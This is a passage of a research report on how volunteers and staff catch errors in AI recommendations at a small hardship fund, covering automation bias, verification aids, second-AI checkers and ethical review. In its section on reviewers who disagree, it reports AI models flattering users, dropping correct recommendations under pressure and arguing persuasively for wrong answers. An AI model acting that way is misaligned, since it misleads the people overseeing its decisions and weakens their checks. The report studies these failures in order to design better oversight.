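The quality of the AI's other work can also mislead reviewers. Coney argues that experienced people use patterns to judge work quickly, so they may not look more closely at a document with the expected structure and a professional tone. Success on hard tasks is usually a fair sign that a human colleague got the easy ones right, but it is less reliable with AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems as "jagged", meaning that they can do some difficult tasks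 well and fail at others that seem simpler. A volunteer who has watched the AI untangle a complicated tenancy agreement should still check whether it read the pay period correctly.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to find errors. In the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors working without AI found fewer growths after their clinics had introduced it than before. Shaw and Nave cite this as a sign that repeatedly deferring to AI can erode people's diagnostic ability.

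The main criticism of this reading is that the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences between patients, a heavier workload or other changes could explain the fall in the detection rate. Even if AI caused the fall, the detection rate can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention when the AI was off. These explanations call for different responses, since practice restores a skill but may do nothing for attention.

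A second, equally limited piece of evidence comes from aviation. Inside Science describes a study in which Stephen Casner and colleagues made instruments such as the airspeed indicator fail while 16 airline pilots flew a simulator. The pilots were good at noticing that something was wrong but less good at working out what. The researchers think automation had eroded the pilots' thinking skills, and they recommend more practice. But a test of how well pilots perform now can't show by itself that they used to perform better.

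The difference between noticing a problem and solving it could also matter at the fund. A volunteer who has stopped calculating household income by hand may still think £620 a week is high for a part-time cleaner. If she can no longer work out the correct figure from the payslips, she may give up and accept the proposed figure or replace it with another wrong one.

Volunteers who join after a charity starts using AI are probably a bigger concern than those who have lost practice. They may never have assessed an application from start to finish, and so may never have learned how. The Allegheny hotline staff, who were good at spotting mistaken scores, had learned the job before the tool existed. Because volunteers leave often, a small charity could replace all its experienced reviewers within a few years without anybody noticing. No study in this section has tested this risk, but it is plausible.

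### How likely reviewers are to catch each kind of error

The percentages below come from different tasks and are not directly comparable. The last column contains inferences about small organisations, not findings.

| Kind of error | What reviewers did in the studies | Strength of evidence | Inference for a small organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits, such as £620 for £260 | Caught 82% (Beck and colleagues) | Moderate: many people, very few tables | Volunteers will catch most of these if they open the payslip |
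| Right figure from the wrong place, such as last year's payslip | Caught about 77% (Beck and colleagues) | Moderate, with the same limits | Similar, if the form shows dates clearly |
| Misapplied rule | Caught 31% (Beck and colleagues) | Weak to moderate: very few tables and no group without AI | Volunteers will miss many, especially where the rules are unwritten |
| Proposal too harsh | Corrected about half the error, slightly less under an AI label (Goulas and colleagues) | Moderate: large randomised experiment, one exercise per teacher | Wrong refusals may stand slightly more often when an AI proposes them |
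| Proposal too lenient | Corrected less than half the error, with no significant effect of the label (Goulas and colleagues) | Moderate for the under-correction, weak for the effect of the label | Wrong approvals will also get through, whoever proposes them |
| Problem that the AI does not flag | Noticed 59% with an aid and 97% without (Skitka) | Moderate: clear effect, but 80 students in a simulator | Volunteers who start from the AI's reasons will miss what it leaves out |
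| Wrong recommendation that other evidence contradicts | Students rejected about 35% (Skitka); people solving puzzles overrode 20%, or 42% with incentives and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | Strong that people follow wrong advice, weak on how often they would in casework | Volunteers will accept many of these unless they check the original documents |
| Discriminatory pattern | Followed biased recommendations 90% of the time (Norton) | Weak to moderate: one university's research on hiring | Volunteers will rarely notice, because each sees too few cases |
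| Rare error among many correct proposals | No catch rate for language models | Weak: expert opinion and simpler laboratory tasks | The catch rate may fall as the AI improves |
| Error that takes a skill the reviewer lacks or has lost | No catch rate | Weak: small studies of doctors and pilots | The risk is probably greatest with volunteers who joined after the AI arrived |

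## What helps reviewers catch errors

Some remedies for missed errors make the AI's output easier to check, and others make reviewers form their own view or stay focused. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on students and online workers, and most of the remedies make reviews take longer.

### Evidence that reviewers can check

In Los Angeles, if someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, which grants the claim without a contest. Court staff first check the claim against a list of legal requirements, such as whether the creditor sued in time. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). They found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced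 the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. The work resembles the fund's in that the paperwork is long, staff have little time, and the person affected rarely objects.

The researchers built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the case file to support each finding. A language model first picks out passages relevant to the requirement. Ordinary software then searches the file for each passage and discards any it cannot find, and the model writes its recommendation from the remaining passages. The reviewer can open the original page with the passage highlighted. This screens out invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can still come from the wrong document or fail to support the conclusion.

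Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned some of them to use the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and 25.9% faster. The assistant helped most when students had to search several pages for a fact. For example, students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance at the time the original lender wrote off the debt.

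The assistant helped much less when students checked whether the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 such defects, compared with 11 for those without it, but the published rates imply that they also wrongly rejected about five more valid claims. They therefore made only 5% fewer total errors on this requirement.

The study also measured over-reliance. Students with the assistant corrected most of its mistakes, but students without it tended to do slightly better on those items. The gains from correct recommendations outweighed these losses. Students with the assistant were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

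No group used the assistant without its quotations, so the study can't show that the quotations caused the improvement. The study also differed from real court work because the students were new to these cases and had up to ten minutes for each one, whereas court staff average about four. Both groups worked from an explicit checklist, which may have helped the students without the assistant. Students used the assistant for only a few hours, so the study can't show whether people would check less carefully after several months. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

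### When explanations help

Quotations can also persuade people who don't check them. In the study described earlier, doctors resisted far fewer of a model's wrong answers when those answers had citations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of sources from that of explanations. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people's own final answers were right.

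| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases. The best format depends on how accurate the AI is. If these percentages held for other AI systems, sources alone would work better than sources with an explanation only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. For a tool that is right nine times out of ten, the fund would do better with sources and an explanation, unless it considered missing an error at least about seven times as harmful as rejecting a correct proposal.

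Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% of the answers right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but left them closed. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, and the sources in this experiment were real and mostly relevant.

In five experiments with 731 people, summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. An explanation like "Household income exceeds the limit" doesn't save the volunteer any effort, because she has to redo the calculation to check it. If the explanation is "£620, paid fortnightly, payslip page 2", she only has to look at one line.

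Helping reviewers catch misapplied rules is much harder, and these are the errors they seem to miss most often. A volunteer can't tell from a reference to "rule 4" whether a lodger's wages count as income. The tool could print the rule's wording beside the fact it relied on, but the volunteer would still have to understand the rule.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a deliberate pause to interrupt a quick diagnosis. Researchers call these methods cognitive forcing because they make a person think at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. In the study, 199 online workers saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its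 suggestion and explanation at once. In the forcing designs, they saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button, depending on the design.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary designs followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, those figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of these cases, so forcing removed only part of the harm from bad advice. Forcing made no difference to overall accuracy for right and wrong suggestions combined. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so these results don't specifically support deciding first.

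Participants tended to give lower ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. They found the forcing designs more complex than the other kind (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but there was no significant difference in how much they wanted to use each. This is fairly weak evidence that people dislike deciding first. The possibility still matters at the fund, because a volunteer who finds the work tedious can stop coming.

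Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's assessment. They gave 150 people in Spain three invented criminal cases with witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of those who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. But when the AI was right, people who judged first did worse, because they did not yet have its help.

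The 74 people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their own judgement. Only 43.2% of them then gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% in the other group, and the difference was not significant. Ten adopted the AI's verdict. The figures imply that 32 chose "medium probability of guilt", so the wrong advice seems to have made people unsure more often than it changed their minds completely.

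A volunteer's first answer may therefore do little good if she can drop it without anyone noticing. The fund could keep that answer on record and send any disagreement with the AI to someone else. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used existing data to compare ordinary AI advice with a version of this arrangement, in which a person and the AI judge separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's view decides.

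This procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than ordinary advice across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. At the fund, that would mean 44 to 98 extra readings a month. At ten minutes each, they would add 7 to 16 hours to the 33 hours for the first readings.

However, when the AI was wrong, the procedure led to the right final answer about 12 percentage points less often than simply giving people the AI's advice. It still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time and the procedure rejected fewer of its correct answers. When people disagreed with a correct AI, they accepted its answer in only 34% of cases, while an independent second person chose the same answer as the AI in 71%.

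A fund that worries most about wrong refusals may not want that trade-off. It could let a volunteer's "approve" stand whenever the AI proposes a refusal, and use a second person only when the AI proposes an approval. The second person also has to be good at the task. Berger and colleagues' procedure did worse than AI advice with explanations in some tests with fake hotel reviews, which people on their own identified correctly only 51.1% of the time. The fund should give disagreements about its rules to its most experienced staff member.

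Deciding first also requires enough time to reach a sensible answer. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to write a reasoned decision based on conflicting documents. With ten minutes, people who had a language model from the start did better than those who began alone, but with 30 minutes the reverse was true. Writing an essay is very different from deciding on a grant, but the result suggests that reviewers shouldn't be asked for a first answer in a two-minute review. Participants' ratings of their own thinking hardly differed between the groups, so volunteers may not notice which order suits them.

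A well-chosen question may be a less demanding form of cognitive forcing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for pieces of writing. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort, although participants thought a different prompt was more helpful. The fund could put the question "What has the AI assumed about this person's income?" above every proposed refusal.

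### Keeping attention on rare errors

Airports add fake threats to baggage scans to keep screeners from missing real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners then see threats more often and get regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. Airports use the fake threats mainly to train and monitor staff, so their wide use is not evidence that screeners find more real weapons.

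Laboratory evidence suggests that adding test cases with known answers might help reviewers catch more errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with known answers to every 250 real ones, and told students the answer after each added display, they found more of the Ts in the real displays. False alarms did not rise significantly. The added displays worked equally well whether they were spread through the task or grouped in a single block.

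In later experiments, students benefited mainly when the added targets resembled the real ones. Eye tracking suggested that they looked more towards similar shapes but did not inspect more of each display. If the fund seeds only miscopied figures, its volunteers may get better at spotting those but no better at noticing a missing document. To keep the same proportion, the fund would also need 40 seeded errors a month alongside 200 real applications. At three minutes each, these would add two hours of reviewing, plus preparation time. Five a month can help measure the catch rate over time but may be too few to affect attention.

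Rotating reviewers and shortening sessions require fewer resources but have weaker evidence behind them. Leigh Coney, the consultant quoted by American Banker, recommends that companies rotate reviews between teams, name a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for errors, and share the results of seeded tests anonymously with everyone. This advice is practical but untested. A fund with six volunteers could easily rotate the sceptic's job, which would also stop the tool's keenest supporter from always being its main checker. It could also split an afternoon of reviewing into half-hour sessions with other work between them. That seems sensible, but none of these studies tested session length.

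Simply making people slow down is less promising. Becker and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which making people wait before responding did not stop them from missing rare targets. A volunteer who must wait 30 seconds before clicking "confirm" may spend that time thinking about something else.

### A second AI as checker

Human checking can take more time than the AI saves. Patrick Hall gives American Banker the example of an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. Using a second AI to do the checking is appealing because it processes every page without fatigue.

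A second AI can help catch only the mistakes it doesn't share with the first. Developers train language models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so different models can learn the same misconceptions. Two models at the fund would also read the same blurred payslip and the same incomplete rulebook. In 2025, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies. Using another supplier's model may help, but it doesn't make the second check independent.

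Suppose eight of the first model's 20 monthly mistakes come from an unwritten rule that neither model was given. The second model catches nine of the other 12 and raises false alarms on nine of the 180 correct proposals. Volunteers now have 18 flagged proposals, which are worth checking because half are wrong. But 11 mistakes remain among the 182 unflagged proposals. Volunteers may check these less carefully because the second model didn't flag them, just as the students in Skitka's flight simulator study missed events that their automated aid didn't announce.

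The second model should at least work from the original documents without seeing the first model's answer, which could influence its own. For many checks, ordinary software is better than another AI. A text search can confirm that a quotation appears in the file, as the court assistant's software did, and a spreadsheet can compare income with the limit. These tools are not prone to a language model's errors, but a wrong figure will still produce a wrong result.

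The fund could also run the same model twice and flag any application on which the two answers differ. Kim and colleagues note that language models often change their answers when asked the same question again, and suggest drawing users' attention to contradictions. In their experiment, people followed 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Two matching answers are weak evidence that the model is right, because it may make the same mistake twice.

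### How the AI should present its recommendations

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews the features of language models that encourage over-reliance, including a confident tone, a tendency to agree with the user and a failure to express uncertainty reliably. The fund cannot retrain its model, but it can specify what every recommendation must contain and test whether the model complies.

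#### Uncertainty and missing information

Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged the answers' accuracy more reliably when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal measure of confidence. The fund can't easily do this because a chatbot's stated confidence may be a poor guide to that internal measure.

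General warnings about AI error seem to be of limited help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people judged whether dark or light cells were more common in an image, with an AI that gave wrong advice on one type of image. In the first phase, people who had been warned that the AI could make errors got 32% of those images wrong, while unwarned people got 35% wrong and people without AI got 4% wrong. In the second phase, the warned group got 15% wrong and the unwarned group got 24% wrong, so the warning may have had some effect later.

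A warning on every recommendation gives a volunteer no reason to look harder at a particular one. A specific warning, such as "The form gives no pay period", gives her a reason and shows her what to check. The tool should therefore list the documents it could not read, the facts it assumed and anything the rules require that is missing from the file. A percentage such as "85% confident" is less useful because it doesn't show her what is uncertain.

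#### Offering options

A single recommendation also draws attention away from the alternatives. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see the AI's recommendation, because the system still explains only one answer. A system could instead give the evidence for and against several answers.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested "Top-2" assistance, which offers two candidate answers, on 122 questions where confidence was low. Compared with working alone, people gained 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and 5.3 when it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The paper treats this difference as a sign of over-reliance. The difference did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. The Top-2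 result does not show that people did worse with two options when the AI was wrong, whereas many single recommendations have been shown to have that effect.

Listing the options helps volunteers when the tool links each one to a fact that would decide between them, such as whether the applicant is paid weekly or fortnightly. Listing just "approve" and "refuse" on every form would tell volunteers nothing new.

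#### Responding to a reviewer who disagrees

A reviewer may question the AI's recommendation before deciding. If a volunteer mistakenly writes "She's over the limit, isn't she?", a model that tends to agree may drop a correct recommendation to approve. The volunteer then believes the AI has independently confirmed her view. In experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that flattering AI responses made people more certain they were right in personal disputes. People also rated those responses better and trusted the AI more, so volunteers' satisfaction with a tool may partly reflect how often it agrees with them.

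A reviewer who correctly challenges a model's output may also get back further arguments for the wrong answer. Randazzo and colleagues analysed how management consultants used GPT-4 in 2023. When the consultants checked or challenged its output, the model often produced more persuasive text in support of its answer. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the study is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it happens today. A volunteer who questions a pay period and gets three more paragraphs of fluent text in reply could easily conclude that her question was mistaken.

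Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, address both problems in published guidance. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty, avoid flattery and influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It also asks Claude to point out apparent mistakes while respecting the user's right to decide. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells models to express uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does, and not to change the facts in an answer to suit how someone phrases a question. Anthropic relies more on describing a character and the reasons for it, while OpenAI relies more on specific rules with examples. Neither document is evidence of how a model will behave inside the fund's tool.

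The fund could apply the same standard to its AI as to its reviewers' overrides. The AI should change its recommendation if the volunteer supplies a relevant fact or points out one it misread, and its reply should name that fact. Otherwise it should keep the recommendation and cite the evidence once, without adding new arguments. A staff member can test this in an hour by giving the AI true corrections on five old applications and false ones on another five. If it accepts all ten, volunteers should not treat its agreement as a second opinion.

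#### A poor and a good recommendation

Suppose that, in the cooker case, the applicant wrote only "£620" for her pay, and the tool could not read her payslip. A poor recommendation might be:

> I recommend refusing this application for a grant towards a cooker because the household income of £620 a week exceeds the fund's limit under rule 4.

A good recommendation for the same application might be:

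> This application can't be decided yet. The form gives her pay as "£620" (question 7) but doesn't give the pay period, and the payslip scan is too blurred to read. If she is paid weekly, she is over the £400 limit and the application should be refused. If she is paid fortnightly, her income is £310 a week and £180 should be approved. Asking her how often she is paid would settle this.

The poor version states an assumption as fact and adds a rule number that makes it more convincing. To find the mistake, the volunteer would have to doubt a clear statement and search the file for the reason. The good version takes longer to read, but it states which fact is missing, what depends on it and how to find out, so she can settle the case with a two-minute phone call.

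The good version depends on the model detecting that the pay period is missing, which it won't always do. The tool should therefore have a separate box for the pay period, which the model must copy from the documents or leave blank, and should give no recommendation while the box is empty.

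## Ethical review before an AI tool is used

A tool that flags every missing pay period can still be wrong for the hardship fund. If the fund's rules count an abusive partner's wages as household income, an accuracy test will mark the resulting refusals as correct. An ethical review before the tool is used covers questions the test leaves out, such as whether those rules are fair.

### What the review adds to an accuracy test

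An accuracy test begins after somebody has chosen a tool, so it can't establish whether the decision should involve AI. Without AI, the fund's volunteers would need 33 hours a month instead of ten. But a better form with a tick box for weekly or fortnightly pay, plus a spreadsheet that compares income with the limit, might cut the 33 hours to 20, or six minutes a form. The AI would then save ten hours instead of 23, and the trustees might decide that this isn't worth the risk. Organisations seldom ask the people affected whether AI should be used. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) reports that Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 projects that involved stakeholders in AI design. Stakeholders helped to set the AI's scope and purpose in only ten of them.

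An accuracy test also needs a set of right answers, which people choose according to their values. If the trustees use last year's decisions as the right answers, the AI will score well by repeating last year's views about who deserves help.

A single score doesn't show which people the errors affect. Suppose a fund has 200 applicants, 40 of whom have irregular pay, and the AI gets 12 of those 40 cases wrong and 8 of the other 160. Its error rate is 10% overall, but 30% for people with irregular pay and 5% for everyone else.

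More data can make a tool more accurate but violate the expectations of the people who supplied it. An applicant who explains that her partner hit her expects somebody at the charity to read her account, and probably doesn't expect a volunteer to paste it into a free chatbot. Public information can raise the same problem. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, point out that people don't consent to research on their data just by making it public. Applicants' social media posts might improve the fund's predictions, but many applicants would feel the charity had spied on them.

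The review should also decide what would make the fund stop using the tool. Once volunteers have learned a tool and the trustees have praised it in the newsletter, everyone has a reason to excuse poor results. It is harder to argue with a rule the trustees wrote beforehand, such as "stop if we find that more than two wrong refusals reached applicants in a month".

### A review in seven steps

Apart from testing the tool, a small team could probably complete these steps in an afternoon of preparation and a two-hour meeting:

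1. Describe the use and the alternative without AI, including who will act on the output.
2. List the people affected, including those who never see the tool, such as an applicant's children.
3. Write the criteria in words that a volunteer could apply.
4. Test the tool on past cases.
5. Name the worst plausible harm.
6. Decide yes, no or a limited trial, and write down what would make you stop.
7. Set a date to review the decision.

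Criteria such as "genuine hardship" fail the third step because two sensible volunteers can read them differently. The fund can check its wording by giving ten old forms to two volunteers who work separately. If they disagree on three, the criteria aren't ready for volunteers or a language model to use.

For the fourth step, two people should agree on the right answers from the original forms, without seeing the AI's proposals or the old decisions. The test should include awkward cases, such as zero-hours contracts and lodgers. Before the test, somebody should remove names and change identifying details. Otherwise, private information will go to a supplier before the fund has decided whether that is acceptable.

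The worst plausible harm may be unlikely, which tempts people to dismiss it. When Bernstein and colleagues ran an ethics review for AI researchers at Stanford University, some early applicants named possible harms only to argue that they were improbable. The organisers then required applicants to explain how their design would reduce each harm. The fund could likewise record, beside each harm, either a change of procedure to reduce it or the trustees' reason for accepting it.

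The fund could run a month-long trial in which the AI produces proposals and volunteers decide every case without seeing them. The fund would learn how the tool performs on current applications without a wrong proposal affecting anyone. A first review three months after the tool goes live seems reasonable, but the fund should hold it sooner if the supplier changes the model or the trustees change the rules.

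### Who takes part when there is no committee

Four reviewers are enough for the hardship fund: a trustee, a volunteer who would use the tool, someone from outside the charity, and a former applicant, whom the fund should pay for their time. The outsider could be the treasurer of a neighbouring charity, and the fund could help review any tool that charity wants to use in return. Stanford's review assigned each proposal to at least two readers, one who knew the field and one with a different perspective.

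The person who chose the tool should describe it and answer questions, then leave before the decision. The supplier can answer questions in writing. Everyone else should declare any connection to the supplier or the tool, including having recommended it to friends. In a charity this small, every insider may have a conflict. If so, the outsider should chair the meeting and the minutes should record the conflicts. People also hesitate to criticise a colleague's project. Stanford's panel kept its first comments anonymous for this reason, but anonymity won't work among four people who know each other. The outsider could instead collect everyone's concerns beforehand and read them out.

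Including one former applicant doesn't give applicants much power. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that collecting people's preferences works best when they have roughly equal power and resources. It examines San Francisco's school assignment system, in which families ranked schools but had few ways to challenge the system itself. A former applicant who can only choose between two versions of an AI tool is in a similar position, so the people at the meeting must be able to reject both.

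### How 412 Food Rescue built an allocation rule

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, went much further in involving the people affected. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff called dispatchers choose where each donation goes. On a busy day, a dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often made the convenient choice, so 20% of recipient organisations got 70% of donations.

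*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year's work on an algorithm to recommend recipients for donated food. The algorithm had to balance sending food where need was greatest against keeping volunteers' drives short. The 23 participants were three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations.

#### Turning opinions into votes

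Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight the person gave each factor, assuming that people usually choose the recipient that scores higher on their own weights. Fifteen participants also wrote their own points system. After comparing the two, ten preferred the learned weights and five preferred their own system. For one of the five, who ran a shelter, the learned weights matched 90% of his answers to new questions and his own system matched 76%, but he thought a policy should rest on principles.

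For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, under which the recipient in place k out of m gets m − k points from each vote. All but one participant thought votes should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

Suppose three pantries are available and the members of each group agree. Staff rank them A, B, C, recipient organisations B, C, A, volunteers B, A, C, and donors C, B, A. Pantry B's score is:

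(46 × 1) + (24 × 2) + (19 × 2) + (11 × 1) = 143

Pantry A gets 111 points and C gets 46. B wins, although the staff have almost half the votes and prefer A. The dispatcher then sees the top 12 recipients, with each group's average ranking, and makes the final choice. Almost all the participants wanted a person to keep that role.

#### Where people disagreed

Every group cared about both need and distance, but staff gave much more weight to travel time and the date of the last donation than to any other factor. The other groups weighted the factors more evenly. One volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food.

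Staff also learned from the exercise that they had been following different rules. Some favoured mid-sized recipients and others favoured large ones. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but some volunteers gave recipients' needs equal weight. One staff member gave priority to poorer areas when she wrote general rules, but to travel time when she chose between specific recipients. The hardship fund should therefore test its criteria on real cases before the trustees approve the wording.

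#### Results and what followed

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The table includes the Gini index, which is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one recipient gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
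| Share of donations to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

This was a simulation, and some of the chosen recipients might have turned the food down. The researchers also didn't test an algorithm that staff had designed alone, so the results can't show what participation achieved. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so donations would probably have become more even under any system that didn't rely on dispatchers' memories and habits. The higher poverty rate is better evidence that the participants' weights mattered, because random choice would not favour poorer areas.

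Participants said they found the process fair, but they were speaking to the researchers who had designed it. The people who ate the food had no vote. Staff of recipient organisations spoke for them, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about the delivery process.

Dispatchers later got a tool called Suggested Nonprofits through Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that the charity uses. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, from July 2024, credits research with Lee. The tool removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then favours those that are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while, the two factors that staff had weighted most heavily. The tool leaves out data on food insecurity because its coverage varies between areas, and the description mentions no stakeholder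 votes. A dispatch coordinator at 412 Food Rescue says the tool helps to spread donations to underserved organisations, but Food Rescue Hero gives no figures. Participation seems to have influenced the choice of factors more than the final rule.

The charity's later AI projects suggest that less risky uses may need less consultation. *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang et al., 2025) describes a language model that sorts volunteers' comments and suggests which donors and recipients staff should contact. The researchers interviewed three organisers before building it. In their test, it found 96% of the problems, and 71% of its flags were correct. A wrong flag may lead to little more than an unnecessary phone call, so a few interviews were probably proportionate.

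The hardship fund can't spend a year on this, but it could use the same kind of paired questions. Six volunteers and two former applicants could each look at 20 pairs of invented applications and choose which one in each pair should get the last £200. Where their answers differ, the trustees need to write a clearer rule.

### Existing instruments

Several organisations have published review methods that a charity can use instead of writing its own. A data protection impact assessment examines risks to people from the use of their personal data, and the law requires one for some uses. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, publishes the Data Ethics Canvas, a worksheet for discussing a data project. Doteveryone, a former British think tank, designed consequence scanning, a workshop for product teams. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed its algorithmic impact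 assessment for applicants seeking access to NHS medical images. Bernstein and colleagues describe Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which makes research funding conditional on ethical review.

The times below are rough estimates for a use as simple as the hardship fund's, except for Stanford's.

| Instrument | What it asks | Time | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | What data do you need, why, what could go wrong for people and what will reduce the risk? | Half a day to several days | Little good evidence on whether it changes projects |
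| Data Ethics Canvas | Where does the data come from, who could benefit or suffer, and how will you involve them? | One or two hours | Little good evidence |
| Consequence scanning | What are the intended and unintended consequences, which do you want, and which should you reduce? | One meeting | Little good evidence |
| Algorithmic impact assessment (Ada Lovelace Institute) | What harms do the project team and members of the public foresee, and how will the team respond? | Several weeks, with a public workshop | Little good evidence |
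| Ethics and Society Review | What are the risks to society, to groups within it and to the world, and how does the design reduce them? | About a page of writing, then a panel review | Self-reported changes in design, and new issues from the panel |

Consequence scanning or the canvas would suit the fund's first meeting. The data protection impact assessment has more precise questions about information, but people can complete it without discussing whether the fund's definition of income is fair. The Ada Lovelace Institute's method gives the public a larger role, but few small charities could afford it for a single tool.

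#### Stanford's evaluation

Stanford's panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a further response on all six large proposals and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. For one AI tutoring system, the panel worried that the AI might replace teachers or focus on the pupils it could most easily retain. The project team agreed to design the system assuming a teacher would be in the room.

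Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects and got replies from 23. Of those who replied, 58% said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. However, 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a further response would do so only if they had to. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name a specific change, although six others expected the review to influence their work later. One team reorganised its whole project around privacy.

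These answers are self-reported. The study did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The panel's comments are stronger evidence. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned. These issues may not all have been important, but the finding is a good reason to have somebody else read the fund's review before the trustees decide.

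### Whether checklists become box-ticking

A person who needs approval for a tool has an incentive to write whatever will get it approved. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes this problem in research funding, where funders' criteria tend to emphasise public benefit and give applicants little reason to mention harm. A chatbot can also fill in an impact assessment in seconds, so a completed form is weak evidence that anybody has thought about the answers.

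In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 people who worked on AI at technology companies. Participants worried that a checklist could reduce difficult judgements to a superficial procedure. But fairness work at their companies often depended on individuals who raised concerns on their own initiative, and a checklist could give these people organisational support. In a small charity, a new volunteer may find it easier to answer a checklist question such as "What is the worst plausible harm?" than to raise an unprompted objection in a meeting. The study collected opinions and did not test whether the checklist made any AI system fairer.

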